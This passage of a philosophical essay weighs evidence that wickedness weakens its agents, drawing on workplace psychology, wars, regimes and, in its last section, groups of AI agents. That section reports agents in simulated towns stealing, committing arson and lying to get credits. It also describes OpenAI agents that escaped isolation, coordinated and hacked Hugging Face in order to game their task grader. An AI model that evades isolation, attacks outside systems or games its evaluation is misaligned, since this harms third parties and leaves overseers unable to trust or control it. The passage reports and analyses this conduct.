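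But Roth and Klehe also compared two kinds of psychopathy. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes people high in secondary psychopathy as impulsive, hostile and easily upset, and those high in primary psychopathy as cold, fearless and calculating. Most of the damage to job performance came from secondary psychopathy. People high in primary psychopathy also did worse than average, but by less.

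This is roughly what Kant would have expected when he said that coolness makes a villain more dangerous. A man who spends two years quietly arranging for his assistant to take the blame is harder to identify and to dismiss than one who throws a stapler at her.

Ruthless people don't seem to have greater intelligence that might make up for some of these disadvantages. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful relationship between dark traits and intelligence.

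### Salaries and promotions

Roth and Klehe's results are about how well people work, not how far they advance in their careers. The evidence on career outcomes is less consistent. Zwarg and colleagues reviewed 43 articles on morality and careers, and noted that some studies link dark or "bright" traits to those outcomes while others find little or no link. In the second group they include *Predicting career success* (2018), which compared the dark triad scores of 287 people with their salaries and leadership positions.

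The evidence is hard to interpret partly because researchers measure success differently. Some use income or rank, and others ask people how satisfied they are with their careers. Zwarg and colleagues report that these two kinds of success correlate at only 0.22 to 0.30. A village librarian can be satisfied with her career without having much power, so only studies of income or rank are much use as evidence about power, and even they measure it indirectly.

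### Problems with the measurements

Most of these studies rely on what people say about themselves. A manipulative person may lie on a questionnaire, though students answering for course credit had little reason to. A more serious problem is that people are often wrong about their own characters. In *Three Nightmare Traits in Leaders*, De Vries reports that people's descriptions of their own personalities at work correlate with others' descriptions of them at no more than about 0.30. He argues that this sharply limits the correlations researchers can find between a leader's view of himself and his employees' view of how he leads. The real effects of a bad character could therefore be larger than the published ones, in either direction.

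The second Anderson study avoided some of this by asking co-workers how much power the participants had, and their answers agreed fairly well with the participants' own. But the participants supplied the co-workers' email addresses, and an office bully probably chose carefully which co-workers to list.

Studies of people in work also leave out those who lost their jobs after being found out. For example, a graduate who was in prison for fraud in 2018 probably didn't answer a researcher's email. If ruthless people ruin their careers more often than others do, those still employed are the luckier or more careful ones, and the studies underestimate the risks of ruthlessness. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because someone like Hume's knave, who hides his dishonesty, may be rated as a pleasant colleague, and his gains are then attributed to pleasantness. According to Iowa State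 University, victims of abusive leaders often find another job instead of complaining, so many ruthless people may be rated as pleasant.

Most of the people in these studies also don't seem very bad. The first group of students in the Anderson study had an average disagreeableness score of 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone two standard deviations above that, more disagreeable than about 98% of the group, scored about 3.4, which means he described himself as only slightly more disagreeable than agreeable. Archelaus drowned a seven-year-old, and it would be rash to draw conclusions about him from people who admit to being rather cold and quarrelsome. Studies of office workers can't show whether the effect of vice grows steadily as people get worse or changes completely at some point.

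Rank at work is also a poor measure of power, if power means the capacity for large effects. Anderson and colleagues define power as the capacity to influence others by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. This definition leaves out anyone who affects people without being in charge of them. For example, a clerk who empties a pension fund greatly affects thousands of lives despite his low rank.

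The impotence claim should also be fairly easy to confirm in organisations, where people who treat others badly usually suffer for it because employees can resign and superiors can refuse a promotion. Even there, the disadvantage was small or absent. Someone who can kill people for resigning is less constrained by the threat of resignation.

### How much a small disadvantage matters

Suppose that better studies found a real disadvantage, and that ruthlessness correlated with power at −0.1. This is more than the Anderson study found, but it is a reasonable size for an effect in this field. Suppose also that both traits have a normal, bell-shaped distribution. If the correlation is *r*, someone who is *x* standard deviations above average in ruthlessness has a chance of being more than *k* standard deviations above average in power of

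$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{k - r x}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. The term *rx* is the average power of people that ruthless, and the square root allows for how much they still differ from one another.

For a very ruthless person, two standard deviations above average, *rx* is −0.2. To be two standard deviations above average in power, he has to be 2.2 standard deviations above the average for people like him. The formula gives him a chance of about 1.4%, compared with about 2.3% for people in general. The disadvantage cuts his chances by about two-fifths, but plenty of people like him will still succeed.

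The next table shows how the chance changes with the correlation.

| Correlation between ruthlessness and power | Chance that a very ruthless person is very powerful |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.3% |
| −0.2 | 0.7% |
| −0.1 | 1.4% |
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% |

In a population of a million, about 22,750 people would be at least two standard deviations above average in power. If ruthlessness made no difference to power, about 520 of them would be at least that far above average in ruthlessness too. If the correlation between ruthlessness and power were −0.1, there would be about 280. At that rate, a country of 50 million adults would have about 14,000 people who were both very ruthless and very powerful.

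A defender of the impotence claim can point out that the disadvantage grows towards the top. The chance of being at least three standard deviations above average in power is about 1 in 740 for people in general and 1 in 1,540 for the very ruthless person, which makes him less than half as likely to reach that level. These figures assume that the bell curve holds at the extremes, where researchers have very few people to check it on. Also, a company or a country usually has one person in charge at a time, so even if ruthless people rarely get the job, one who does can do a great deal of harm.

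## Evidence from wars, conquests and regimes

Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany in January 1933 and held power until he shot himself in April 1945. People who think evil is impotent point out that the empire he said would last a thousand years lasted twelve, and that he left Germany in ruins. Their opponents reply that in those twelve years his government conquered most of Europe and murdered about six million Jews and millions of other people. The two sides agree on these facts but disagree about how much of the ruin his wickedness caused, and how much comfort to take from ruin that came so late.

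### What expelling the scientists cost

In April 1933 Germany's new Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university teachers. More than a thousand academics lost their posts, about 15% of the total. They included the mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist Max Born, who later won a Nobel Prize. According to a well-known story, David Hilbert told the education minister that there was no mathematics left at Göttingen now that the Jews had gone.

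These dismissals created a kind of experiment, because some departments lost a large part of their staff and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to how well their research was going. Allied bombing later destroyed some departments' buildings and missed others. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the two kinds of loss. When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and the fall persisted in the long run. When it lost 10% of its physical capital, output fell by only 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered. For the same percentage lost, the Nazis' own law therefore did about four times as much immediate damage to German science as the bombing did.

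This is good evidence that one wicked policy reduced what Germany could do. It is less clear that the policy also harmed the work of the scientists who stayed. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger used records from 1925 to 1938 to follow the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts, and found no sign that losing good colleagues in their own department made them less productive. Deutsch's argument about closed societies would lead us to expect some wider harm. It may have come later, or in subjects that depend more on discussion, but Germany's measured loss was mostly the work that the expelled scientists would have done.

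Other countries got that work instead. Waldinger, Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found in 2014 that American patents rose by about 31% in the refugees' fields of chemistry. Two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in 1940 that a few kilograms of one kind of uranium might be enough for a bomb. Hans Bethe, who had lost his post at Tübingen, ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

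The bomb didn't defeat Hitler, since Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test. The German army had overrun Poland, Norway, the Low Countries and France by the summer of 1940, seven years after the dismissals. The policy would have done Germany terrible harm in a longer war, but the loss of the scientists seems to have made little difference to how much of Europe it could conquer in this one.

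### Why Germany lost the war

To blame the defeat on wickedness, we would need to show that a more decent government with the same army, factories and enemies would have done better. It might have done so in several places.

In the summer of 1941, many villagers in Ukraine and the Baltic countries welcomed the German army because they hoped it would free them from Stalin. But the Germans kept the hated collective farms, took the grain and planned to let millions starve. Of the about 5.7 million Soviet soldiers they captured, about 3.3 million died, many of them in open fields during the first winter. Red Army soldiers heard about this, which gave them a strong reason not to surrender. By 1942 Germany was so short of workers that it was forcibly sending civilians from the same regions to German factories.

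Even so, perhaps a million Soviet citizens served the German forces in some way, often because the alternative was starving in a camp. A kinder occupation would also have defeated the purpose of the invasion. Hitler wanted the land for German settlers and the grain for German cities, so he had little use for the goodwill of the people living there. A Germany that set out to free Ukraine would have had more power to do something Hitler didn't want to do, so the comparative reading of the claim is hard to apply.

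The murder of the Jews is a clearer case of an agent losing something it needed through its own malice. In November 1943, the SS shot about 42,000 Jews in and around Lublin in two days. Many of them were prisoners who had been working for the German war effort, and a tyrant who was merely indifferent to them would have kept them working.

Hitler's broken promises also hurt him by making his later ones less credible. In September 1938 he said that the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, was his last territorial demand in Europe. When he took Prague six months later, the British government stopped believing him and promised to defend Poland. When he offered Britain peace in 1940, his word carried very little weight. But by the time Britain stopped believing him, he had already taken Austria and most of Czechoslovakia without a war, partly by lying.

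Contempt may have damaged Hitler's judgement. German planners expected to beat the Soviet Union in a single summer, partly because they thought its people were inferior and its state was rotten.

The Allies' advantage in resources weakens the case that the Nazis' vices caused Germany's defeat. By the end of 1941 Germany was at war with the British Empire, the Soviet Union and the United States, which together had far more people, steel and oil. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that the Allies' total output was about twice that of the Axis countries in 1942 and about three times as large in 1944. Germany under the Kaiser committed far fewer crimes but also lost a war against Britain, Russia and the United States, so Germany could lose this sort of war without the Nazis' particular vices.

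A defender of the claim can reply that only a reckless government would have taken on all three at once. That is fair, but recklessness is a lack of executive virtue, and the Kaiser's ministers had been reckless too. The defender can also rightly say that aggression brought the coalition together, but not all of its members were virtuous. The Red Army did most of the fighting on land, and it served a dictator who had starved and shot millions of his own people. Stalin had also divided Poland with Hitler, and joined the other side only because Hitler attacked him.

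The Nazis killed faster than any of these weaknesses could take effect. In 2019 the mathematician Lewi Stone used railway records to estimate that they murdered about 1.47 million Jews in August, September and October 1942, roughly a quarter of all the Jewish victims. Germany was still near the height of its power, and the Allies took another two and a half years to defeat it.

### Armies that mistreat their own soldiers

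A single war can't show whether unjust states usually fight badly, so the political scientist Jason Lyall collected data on many. His book *Divided Armies* (2020) uses a dataset called Project Mars, which covers 250 conventional wars since 1800 and the 229 states and other groups that fought in them. Earlier datasets had left out many non-Western wars. In an interview, *Q&A with Members* (Mendez-Beck and Leaver), Lyall says that 134 assistants gathered the information from sources in 21 languages.

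Lyall wanted to know how unequal each army was on the eve of war. For each ethnic group he took its share of the army, *p*, and a score for how the state had treated it, *t*, which is 0 for full membership of the nation, 0.5 for discrimination and 1 for violent repression. The army's inequality is then

$$\sum_i p_i\,t_i$$

which runs from 0 to 1. If 60% of the soldiers come from the favoured group, 30% from groups that suffer discrimination and 10% from a group the state has attacked, the score is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25.

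Lyall judged performance by four things: how many enemies an army killed for each soldier it lost, whether its soldiers deserted in large numbers, whether they went over to the enemy, and whether commanders had to station troops behind the lines to shoot men who ran away. As inequality rose, armies did worse on all four. He gives three reasons. Men whose government has attacked their families don't see why they should die for it. Soldiers from different groups stop trusting one another and sharing information. And members of a persecuted group stick together, which makes it easier for them to plan an escape.

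His favourite example is the Mahdi state in what is now Sudan. Its founder, the Mahdi, united many tribes in one army and drove out the Egyptians and the British by 1885. He died soon afterwards, and his successor, the Khalifa, favoured his own people and turned on several of the tribes that had joined the Mahdi, while still conscripting their men. The army's inequality score rose from about 0.01 to about 0.67. When the British came back in 1896, soldiers deserted in large numbers, and the Khalifa had others shot to make the rest fight. At Omdurman in 1898 he lost more than 10,000 men in a morning, while his opponents lost about fifty.

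Lyall defended the book in a debate, *ISSF Roundtable XII-11* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2021). Kristen Harkness, one of the reviewers, points out that the Mahdi had mostly faced Egyptian troops, while the Khalifa faced a large, better-armed British force. When British units fought the Mahdi's united army in 1884, they beat it easily. Lyall replies that the Mahdi's men didn't desert or change sides even then. Both points can be true, since injustice explains why the Khalifa's army fell apart and machine guns and artillery killed many of its men.

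Another reviewer, Alexander Downes, asks why so many relatively equal armies fight badly. Among the quarter of armies with the least inequality, 119 lost more men than they killed and 99 suffered mass desertion. His best example is France and Germany in 1940, whose inequality scores were both very low, at 0.04 and 0.075. Germany still destroyed the French army in six weeks. Lyall accepts that when two armies are about equally fair, other factors decide the result. Fairness seems to prevent certain disasters, but it doesn't guarantee that an army will fight well.

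Nazi Germany's low inequality score also matters more to the impotence claim than anything else in the debate. The Nazis had barred Jews from the army, and a group with no soldiers in an army adds nothing to its inequality. The measure was never meant to record what an army does to other people. A state can murder a whole people and still field a very equal army, just as pirates could be fair to their shipmates. Lyall's result is strong evidence that injustice towards the people you depend on makes you weaker, but it gives no reason to think that injustice towards anyone else does.

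An army can mistreat its own soldiers and still win a war. Lyall tells Reiter and colleagues that Central Asians in the Red Army were conscripts who faced violence from their own side if they failed to fight. The Red Army suffered appalling losses and still took Berlin. Lawfare's review of Lyall's book leaves open whether inequality in the ranks helps to explain Russia's poor performance in its invasion of Ukraine, but an army can perform poorly and still flatten a city such as Mariupol.

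### Whether democracies win their wars

If justice at home makes a state stronger, democracies should do well in war. Hungarian Conservative's *How Democracies and Autocracies Fight Wars* reports, using figures from a standard dataset, that democracies won 75% of the wars they fought between 1816 and 1990.

The best-known explanation for why democracies tend to win wars comes from Dan Reiter and Allan Stam's *Democracies at War* (2002). They argue that elected leaders who lose a war usually lose their jobs, so these leaders start only wars they expect to win, and a free press helps them by exposing bad plans. They also argue that soldiers who think of the government as theirs show more initiative in battle. They attribute democracies' victories to these factors, not to greater wealth or better allies. In their data, democracies won more than nine in ten of the wars they started, while other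 states won about six in ten, but the democracies had started only about fifteen wars.

With numbers this small, the result depends heavily on which wars are counted. Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, objected that the analysis left out draws. Suppose a country fights 20 wars, wins 12, loses 3 and draws 5. Its win rate is 80% if we ignore the draws and 60% if we count them. When Downes included the draws, democracies no longer had a statistically significant advantage, whether they had started the war or been attacked.

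Vietnam was one of the missing draws, and Downes looked closely at how it began. President Johnson's senior officials knew that sending more troops would probably lead to a long and costly stalemate, but they sent them anyway. Johnson thought that pulling out would cause a political backlash and wreck his social reforms at home. Concern about voters, which was supposed to deter him from fighting a bad war, therefore contributed to the decision to fight.

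Reiter, Stam and Downes continued the argument later that year in *Another Skirmish in the Battle over Democracies and War* (2009). A more recent article, *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025), starts by observing that democracies seem less likely to win the longer a war goes on. This may be because the wars they choose well are the ones they finish quickly. Still, the pattern poses a difficulty for the view that virtue is an advantage in the long run.

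Even if Reiter and Stam are right, their finding does little to support the impotence claim, because democracy is a poor measure of virtue. An elected government answers to its voters, not to the people it bombs or colonises. Democratic Athens voted to kill the men of Melos, a small island that had refused to join its empire, and to sell the women and children into slavery. When Michael Horowitz asks Lyall whether inequality in armies is just a measure of dictatorship, Lyall points out that the United States fought most of its wars with segregated forces. He found only a weak correlation, −0.22, between how democratic a state was and how unequal its army was. Downes argued in an earlier book, *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), that democracies have been more likely than other states to attack civilians in long wars of attrition.

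If democracies win by choosing weak opponents, as proposed, they win because they are prudent. This does them little moral credit, since wrongdoers can choose their targets just as carefully.

### Unarmed crowds against dictators

A better test would be how often dictators' subjects get rid of them. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Stephan collected 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or drive out an occupier. Chenoweth began as a sceptic about nonviolence, and the rules were strict. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), a campaign needed at least 1,000 participants and counted as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. By that standard, Gandhi's campaign was only a partial success, because the British took too long to leave. More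 than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones.

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, brought the figures up to 2019, by which time 565 campaigns had begun and ended.

| | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Partly succeeded, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failed, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
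| Succeeded since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

The nonviolent campaigns did better mainly because more people could join them. A large and varied crowd is likely to include friends and relatives of the security forces. When Serbs converged on Belgrade in 2000 to force Slobodan Milošević from office, the police ignored an order to fire, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. This is what the consent theory of power predicts. Campaigners may also choose nonviolence where they already have a good chance of winning, but Chenoweth reports that the advantage remains after controlling for the type of regime, its military strength and how harshly it represses people.

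The last row of the table shows that nonviolent campaigns now succeed less often. In the 1990s, 65% of them succeeded. Since 2010 the rate has been little more than half that, and Harvard Magazine still put it below 34% in July 2025. In the 2020 article, Chenoweth blamed the movements more than the rulers. The movements' average size at their peak had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%, and they relied too much on street marches and too little on strikes. By 2025 Chenoweth gave more weight to what rulers do. Fewer soldiers and police officers now change sides, because governments train them not to, purge those whose loyalty is in doubt, and bring in foreigners for the most brutal work. For example, Saudi troops, who were unlikely to have relatives among the protesters, helped to put down the protests in Bahrain.

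Digi24's *De ce protestele masive nu mai aduc democrația* reports a study that found the same decline in a different way. Ida Rudolfsen, Marianne Dahl and two colleagues examined how mass protest affected dictatorships between 1900 and 2019. Protest was associated with democratisation only from the early 1980s to about 2011, a period they call a golden age. Before that, it often brought down a ruler without leading to democracy. In Ethiopia in 1974, for example, strikes and protests helped to topple Emperor Haile Selassie, but a military dictatorship replaced him. From about 2011 to 2019, mass protest wasn't associated even with the fall of regimes.

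Harvard's Ash Center reports in *Nonviolent Action Lab* that mass movements demanding democracy have failed in about 90% of cases since 2010, which doesn't fit well with a success rate of nearly 34%. Perhaps the Ash Center includes only movements that demanded democracy and counts them as successful only if they got it, which is harder than removing a president. Some movements still remove presidents. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* describes a wave of youth-led protests, from Indonesia to Peru, that toppled some governments and ended in crackdowns elsewhere, and Madagascar's president fled the country in October 2025.

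Over the whole period in the table, a ruler who faced an unarmed campaign had about an even chance of defeating it or surviving by making concessions, and better odds against an armed one. Since 2010, rulers have survived about two-thirds of unarmed campaigns and more than nine-tenths of armed ones. The table covers only rulers whose subjects managed to organise a campaign. A ruler's dependence on obedience is therefore a real weakness, but the rate at which people can exploit it has changed a great deal within one lifetime, and rulers have worked to change it. If this weakness were a necessary limit on wicked power, the rate ought to have been steadier.

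### The Mongols and the Congo

Rulers who are cruel mainly to outsiders have less to fear from their own soldiers. In 1206 Genghis Khan became ruler of all the tribes of Mongolia, most of which had been fighting one another for generations. He divided his army into units of ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand. After defeating a tribe he usually killed its leaders and spread its men among his own units, so that they couldn't plot together. His army was also fairer than most of those it fought, because he promoted men for ability and loyalty more than for birth, and his officers collected the loot and shared it out by fixed rules.

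A city outside the Mongol empire that surrendered at once would pay tribute and keep most of its people, while one that resisted could expect a massacre. Medieval chroniclers say that more than 700,000 people died at Merv, in what is now Turkmenistan, in 1221. That figure is hard to believe for any city of the time, but the Mongols undoubtedly killed an enormous number of people there and in dozens of other places. These massacres made later conquests easier, because the next city had usually heard about them and was more likely to surrender.

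Genghis was still winning wars when he died in 1227. His sons and grandsons made his empire the largest land empire in history. It split up after about 1260 because they quarrelled over who should rule it, so Plato's point about factions did eventually apply to them. But the parts were powerful too. Mongols ruled China until 1368, and Russian princes paid them tribute until about 1480.

A defender of the view that evil is impotent might say that the Mongols succeeded through their virtues: discipline, loyalty, a rough fairness and tolerance of other people's religions. I don't think anybody should deny that, but these virtues didn't stop the Mongols from massacring the people of Merv.

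King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885, though he never went there. In Belgium, a constitution and parliament limited his power, but in the Congo nothing did. His agents took women hostage until their husbands brought in enough wild rubber, and soldiers cut off the hands of the dead, and sometimes of the living, to prove that they hadn't wasted bullets. Nobody took a census at the time, so estimates of deaths from violence, hunger and disease range from about a million to ten million or more.

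Leopold presented all this to Europe as a campaign against the slave trade, and for years most people believed him. E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that the ships from the Congo came into Antwerp full of rubber and ivory and went back with little except guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber, and started a campaign that helped force Leopold to hand the colony to Belgium in 1908.

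The case supports the impotence claim in two ways. Leopold's soldiers were mostly African conscripts whom his officers flogged and underfed, and they mutinied several times, as Lyall's work would lead us to expect. Exposure also ended the king's rule. But the mutineers never took the colony from him, and the exposure took 23 years. Belgium then paid him millions of francs in thanks for what it called his sacrifices, and he was very rich when he died the next year.

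### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall's earlier study, *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), found evidence against the common view that cruelty to civilians backfires by driving survivors to join the enemy.

Between 2000 and 2005, Russian artillery in Chechnya often fired at villages more or less at random, sometimes because the gunners were drunk. Lyall matched 159 pairs of similar villages, one shelled and one not, and compared how many attacks rebels made from each before and after the shelling. Attacks from the shelled villages fell by about 24% relative to the others, though they should have risen if cruelty backfires. Nor did they rise where the shelling had killed more people.

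The study covers about three months on either side of each strike, so it can't show what the children in those villages did ten years later. Some of the fighters may also have moved elsewhere. The result doesn't hold everywhere, either. Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas found in 2011 that when American aircraft bombed South Vietnamese villages, the villages tended to pass into communist hands. Indiscriminate violence sometimes strengthens the enemy, but the Chechen case is evidence against the claim that it always fails.

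### Few cases and no deadline

Arguments about wicked regimes usually rely on short lists of examples. Suppose historians agree on ten thoroughly vicious regimes, and six of them fell within fifty years. The true rate of collapse within fifty years could easily be anything from about 26% to 88%. Even ten may be too high a count, because Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and imperial Japan all lost the same war to the same coalition, so their defeats are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

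Losing also affects how wicked a regime looks. We know so much about the Nazis' crimes largely because the Allies captured their files and put their leaders on trial. Leopold had time to burn the Congo's records before he gave up the territory. If winners can hide more of their crimes than losers can, historians will find a link between wickedness and defeat even where there isn't one.

People who say that evil fails in the long run seldom say how long that is. Every regime falls eventually, including the decent ones. If a regime has a chance *h* of falling in any given year, the chance that it has fallen after *t* years is

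$$1-(1-h)^t$$

Suppose that vicious regimes have a 2% chance of falling each year and decent ones 1%. After a century, 87% of the vicious regimes and 63% of the decent ones will have fallen. After five centuries, more than 99% of both will have fallen. The fall of a tyranny is therefore almost no evidence that vice weakens regimes. We need to know whether tyrannies fall sooner than other governments in similar circumstances, and by how much. No evidence can refute the claim that tyrannies eventually fall unless the claim specifies a date. If a critic points out that Stalin died in office after nearly thirty years in power, a defender can reply that the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

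A regime's lifespan is also a poor measure of the harm it does. A regime that kills 20,000 people a year for a century and one that kills 500,000 a year for four years both kill two million. The Khmer Rouge, who took power in Cambodia in April 1975, were close to the second. They emptied the cities, killed many of the country's doctors and teachers, and then began killing one another. They also raided villages in Vietnam, which had a much stronger army.

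The Khmer Rouge are a very strong example for the view that evil is impotent. They destroyed the skills they needed, turned on their own followers and provoked Vietnam, which drove them from the capital in January 1979, after less than four years. Their fall saved the people they would have killed next, but by then they had caused the deaths of between one and a half and two million Cambodians, about a fifth of the population or more.

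## Evidence from groups of AI agents

AI agents are language models that act through software tools and can keep working for hours or days. Researchers can start several groups of agents from the same position and change only the model behind them. This is similar to rerunning the history of Cambodia under kinder rulers to see how long they would have lasted, which nobody can do. This section uses words such as "lie" and "steal" to describe what the agents did in these experiments, without making any claim about what went on inside them.

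### Five simulated towns

In the spring of 2026 the company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns with ten agents in each. All five had the same places, jobs and rules, and ran for up to 15 days (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*). Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mix of the four models.

Each agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned by persuading the others to vote them a grant. They could also pass laws at the town hall, punch one another, set fire to buildings and steal up to ten credits at a time. The agents were told in their instructions that violence and theft were illegal. The researchers counted every successful punch, theft or arson as a crime.

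The crime totals in the table come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the numbers of survivors from Akkil and colleagues.

| Model running the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| All four models | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

The Claude and Grok towns fit the idea that evil is impotent, but the GPT-5-mini and Gemini towns do not. The Claude agents committed no crimes and all survived, while the Grok agents robbed and punched one another and were all dead in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents were almost as law-abiding as the Claude agents, but they died within a week because they didn't do what they needed to do to stay alive. The Gemini town had by far the most crime, and all its agents survived.

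The Grok and Gemini towns had about the same rate of crime, roughly 46 a day (183 crimes in four days for Grok and 683 in fifteen for Gemini), but Grok's town died out while Gemini's kept all its agents. Agents died only if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them, so crime could kill them only indirectly, for example by taking the credits a victim needed to recharge. A town could apparently survive a lot of crime if its agents kept recharging, which is closer to an executive virtue than a moral one.

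The mixed town is harder to interpret. Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes there, not 352, and attribute 216 of them to two Gemini agents called Flora and Mira. They suggest crime may have levelled off because the agents had begun to restrain one another. Emergence AI says it levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which seems a simpler explanation.

Agents also behaved differently depending on which agents they lived with. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4% in the mixed one. Claude agents committed no violations in their own town and three in the mixed one. All three were by an agent called Kade, which threatened Flora once and stole from it twice after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice. Moral virtue is supposed to be a settled disposition, and it isn't clear that these agents had one.

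These results come from one representative run of each town. The researchers ran each town several times and saw the same general pattern, though the numbers varied. They don't claim to have shown what caused the differences between the towns. They also chose cheap models, which differed in ability, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have kept its agents alive because it was better at planning rather than better behaved.

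The instructions may also have encouraged some of the crime. They told agents that they could restore their influence by asserting dominance, and gave punching as an example, even though they called it criminal. An agent that punched its neighbours was therefore breaking one instruction but arguably following another. The instructions also told the "conflict mediator" to manufacture conflict.

### Lies and failed bribes

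The Claude town was less virtuous than its crime figure suggests. Akkil and colleagues compared agents' statements with their credit records and found 18 confirmed cases in which a Claude agent deceived others, more than in any other town. In nearly all of them, the agent said it had no credits left and was about to shut down when it still had some. The count exaggerates the difference between towns, because a lie told to five neighbours counts as five cases.

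The town kept working despite these lies. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, and added 32 articles to their constitution. Hume's sensible knave, who cheats a little but otherwise keeps the rules, would have fitted in quite well.

The Grok town gives Plato more support. Its agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times, but hardly any of these deals went through. In one that did, two agents voted for each other's proposals without exchanging any credits. No bribe succeeded in any of the five towns, because the promised payment never arrived, the other agent voted the wrong way, or it gave the money back. Plato would expect this of people who cheat whenever it suits them, though some of the agents may just have been bad at carrying out a plan.

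### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger group of agents cooperated far better in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software, and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. It meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

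About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Each agent had its own task to pass. Those with impossible tasks could pass only by fooling the marking system, so they looked together for a method that would work for everyone. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the marking worked.

They soon divided up the work. One agent took over the notes of another that had the same task and less computing time left, and then gave out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from this agent, directly or through others. Other agents coordinated the attack itself and assigned members of the group to different parts of it.

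The agents also developed rules that let an agent claim a job, tell others to leave a shared file alone, or veto a plan. When the agent in charge of a shared file stopped answering, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, and then took over. When the first agent came back, it thanked the teammate. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys so that others could check who had sent them.

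Many agents took risks for the group. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that tried them, so recruiters looked for agents with little computing time left and urged them to volunteer. One volunteer ran a test that the others thought might crash it for good. It never reported back, and they warned everyone not to repeat the test. Another agent still had plenty of time left and was reluctant, but it agreed after reasoning that its own chances were already close to zero. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents benefiting from others' work without contributing.

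Cooperation sometimes broke down. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about forty seconds to veto it before going ahead. Another told the rest to leave its work alone, then found that it had been overwritten. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment dropped its own attempt to avoid failing its task. None of this broke up the group. Early on 12 July many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

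The investigators had six days to read millions of words, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. The analysing agents made mistakes, and Wijk and colleagues warn that these may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the claims about why the studied agents acted as they did.

### What Plato would say about the agents

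Plato would probably say that the agents succeeded because they were just to one another, and this is plausible. They shared what they found, mostly kept their promises and asked one another's permission. One of them vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a hacked account because it thought this would be manipulative, and the agent that had suggested the plan dropped it. They still kept attacking Hugging Face, although many of them had recognised that they had no authority to do so. Like the pirates, they were more dangerous to outsiders because they treated one another well.

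Much of their cooperation was in their own interest. The investigators used AI tools to examine 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and found that 97 wanted information about the marking, while only 21 mentioned helping or empowering the group. Agents with a common aim have less to quarrel about than thieves who have to divide the loot.

But self-interest doesn't easily explain the sacrifices. Unlike the thieves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that is about to stop running has no next job to lose, so a selfish one would have no reason to keep its promises. Suppose a volunteer has a 2% chance of passing its own task, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. If it gives up its task to run the experiment, the group can expect to gain three passes and lose 0.02 of one. A selfish volunteer would refuse, because it would count only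 its own loss.

The agents' origins may explain why they agreed. About 95% of them were copies of a single OpenAI model, and an OpenAI researcher said that its agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. These agents may therefore have been disposed to trust one another from the start, whereas human thieves have to find out slowly whom they can trust. The other 5%, which ran on a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also joined in.

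Copies might also find it easier to recognise one another, as Gauthier's conditional cooperators need to do. Suppose that two cooperators recognise each other 99% of the time and that a cheat manages to exploit a cooperator in only 1% of their meetings. Gauthier's formula then requires

$$\frac{0.99}{0.01} > 1 + \frac{1}{r}$$

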